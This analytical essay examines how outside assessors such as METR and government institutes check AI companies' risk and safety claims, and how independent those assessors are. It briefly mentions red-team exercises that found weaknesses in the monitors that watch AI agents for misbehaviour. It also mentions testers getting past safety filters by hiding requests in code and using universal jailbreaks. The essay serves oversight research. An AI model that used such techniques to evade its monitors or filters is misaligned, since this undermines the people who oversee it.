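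An earlier risk report, from February 2026, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that the risk of it automating research was therefore very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer show what it was unable to do, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published this criticism in May with an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and promised another if the final version differed materially. A reader of the report alone could have seen that its evidence was thin, but METR had also seen non-public evidence and could tell whether Anthropic was withholding a stronger case.

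Assessors can also get a document changed before the public sees the final version. Anthropic sent METR one version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, and a revised one on March 3. METR (2026) reviewed both, published the two reviews on March 12 with an account of how they differed, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the newer version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the March version, found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

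This process keeps some errors from lasting, but it can also hide how bad the first draft was. During the first such review, in October 2025, both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions. METR (2025) concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. Correcting a misleading sentence in a private draft keeps it from misleading the public, but once the sentence is public, a quiet correction in the next version leaves the people who relied on it uninformed. METR partly solves this problem by publishing its original reviews alongside the updated ones.

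Sometimes an assessor can't confirm a claim. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. According to METR (2026), the model did too well for these tasks to provide an upper limit, and METR would need more hard ones. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on earlier trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

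The review of Mythos 5.1 three months later depended even more on the company. METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days of access to the model and ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it for the system card. An outside assessor's name in a system card can therefore provide much less assurance than it seems to. If Anthropic had misreported its benchmark scores, METR might have caught a glaring inconsistency, but it would probably have repeated a modest exaggeration.

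METR has found more when it could attack systems directly. METR's *Updates*, its list of publications, describes two exercises in which outsiders tried to defeat the systems that monitor a developer's own AI agents for misbehavior. In the first, one METR employee spent three weeks on some of Anthropic's systems and found several new weaknesses. In the second, published in October 2026, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks on OpenAI's systems and found a number of weaknesses. Nobody could have done this without inside access. A weakness shows that a claim of complete coverage would be false, but it doesn't prove that the company lied about its monitoring, since the company may not have known about the weakness.

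These disagreements are mostly about how well the evidence supports a conclusion. None exposed an invented test result or a concealed incident, perhaps because there were none to find or because they were outside the assessors' scope. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach came out nine days before two outside researchers exposed the wiki incident, but the investigation may not have covered that incident.

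### Government testers and the law

Government institutes have also found flaws that companies missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, non-public versions of the filters meant to block dangerous requests. The testers got past the filters in several ways, including disguising requests in code and using universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a safeguard across many questions. The companies used the findings to strengthen their filters.

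The public benefited from the improved filters, even though outsiders couldn't have followed the testing as it happened. Some delay is sensible before publishing a flaw that criminals could exploit. Delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a company exaggerated how carefully it had tested a model, because publishing that doesn't help attackers.

Laws so far mostly require developers to report on themselves. The European code of practice, for example, asks them to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including in the development of other models. Officials can later compare such a report with other evidence, but they can't do much to check it if the developer's account is all they have. California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit either, and the state was still considering mandatory independent verification in the fall of 2026.

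Companies have made voluntary promises instead. Anthropic notes that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went further, proposing legislation that would require outside testing and put evaluators inside frontier labs. A legal duty would matter most at companies with something to hide, since they have the least reason to agree to outside assessment voluntarily.

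### Whether dependence on access softens assessors

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Amodei's comparison of the evaluators he wanted to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't send them away, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The essay also quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands.

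The essay's argument about money is more mixed. METR takes valuable free tokens from Anthropic, and some of its funding can be traced to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. But METR runs on donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it wouldn't go bankrupt if Anthropic stopped the tokens. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Financially, it is much more independent than the auditors in Gujarat, who relied on fees from the plants they measured.

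Assessors' dependence on companies for access is the harder problem. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an assessor shut out of one loses a large part of its field, whereas an accounting firm that loses one client has many others. An assessor may therefore soften a criticism without anyone asking it to. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic show that assessors don't always do this, but not how often they do, because a finding that an assessor tones down or never pursues leaves no public trace.

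In Gujarat, the rechecks kept auditors honest. AI assessors face no equivalent check, and redactions make it hard for outsiders to do their own. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell which assessors are competent and which are too friendly to companies. Cotra, who works at METR, also thinks that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. On this view, assessors will be more useful if they produce new evidence about what companies are doing than if they only judge whether existing claims are true.

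OpenAI's use of four assessors could substitute for rechecks, but only if their scopes overlap. If two of them independently examined the same incident records, each would know that the other might report what it left out. A regulator could go further by randomly assigning assessors to companies.

Assessors also create security risks for the company. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer can reasonably hesitate to let its most valuable secrets leave its own systems. This risk is a stronger reason to have assessors work on the company's machines, as METR's team does at Anthropic, than to keep their conclusions from the public.

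### From detection to publication

An embedded assessor exposes a misrepresentation only if it falls within the assessor's scope, the assessor finds and reports it, and the evidence survives redaction. If a, g and h are the chances of these three steps,

Pr(exposure by an assessor) = a × g × h

Nobody has measured these shares for AI companies, but the Gujarat figures suggest how much the share of problems that assessors report could vary. Suppose a and h are both 50%. Assessors who reported 86% of problems, like the auditors under the reform, would expose 22% of misrepresentations, while assessors who reported 35%, like the auditors whom the plants chose, would expose 9%. Even at the higher rate, most misrepresentations would stay hidden because of the limits on scope and publication.

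Knowing an assessor's scope also changes how reassuring a clean report is. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being a misrepresentation. If readers know only that honest assessors work at the company, and no problem becomes public, the chance falls to about 16%. If they also know that the assessors examined this claim and that no important evidence was redacted, it falls to about 3%. A plain account of what the assessors examined and what the company removed can therefore be more useful to the public than a glowing summary.

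Assessors can expose misrepresentations much faster when all three steps succeed. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports came out within about three months of the versions they concerned, and in one case after nine days, whereas the three OpenAI secrets that only insiders revealed took ten to 27 months. This comparison somewhat overstates assessors' speed, because Anthropic had invited METR to review those reports and knew that it would publish. A hidden incident would take longer to expose because someone would have to find it first. But an assessor who arrives late can still examine old records, as the new auditors of Arthur Andersen's former clients did.

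Exposure takes longer when a company asks an assessor to delay publication and the assessor agrees. If the assessor needs two months to find a problem and one to write it up, a three-month delay doubles the time to exposure. The company may have a good reason for asking, such as a security hole it hasn't yet fixed. The assessor could reduce the harm from the delay by immediately announcing that it has a finding and that the company has asked for a delay, without giving details of the finding.

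Assessors may also prevent some misrepresentations. The plants in Gujarat polluted less once they expected accurate audit reports. Similarly, a developer that knows an outsider will read its internal figures has a reason to describe them carefully. That reason holds even if some findings never become public, as long as the company can't be sure in advance which ones will.
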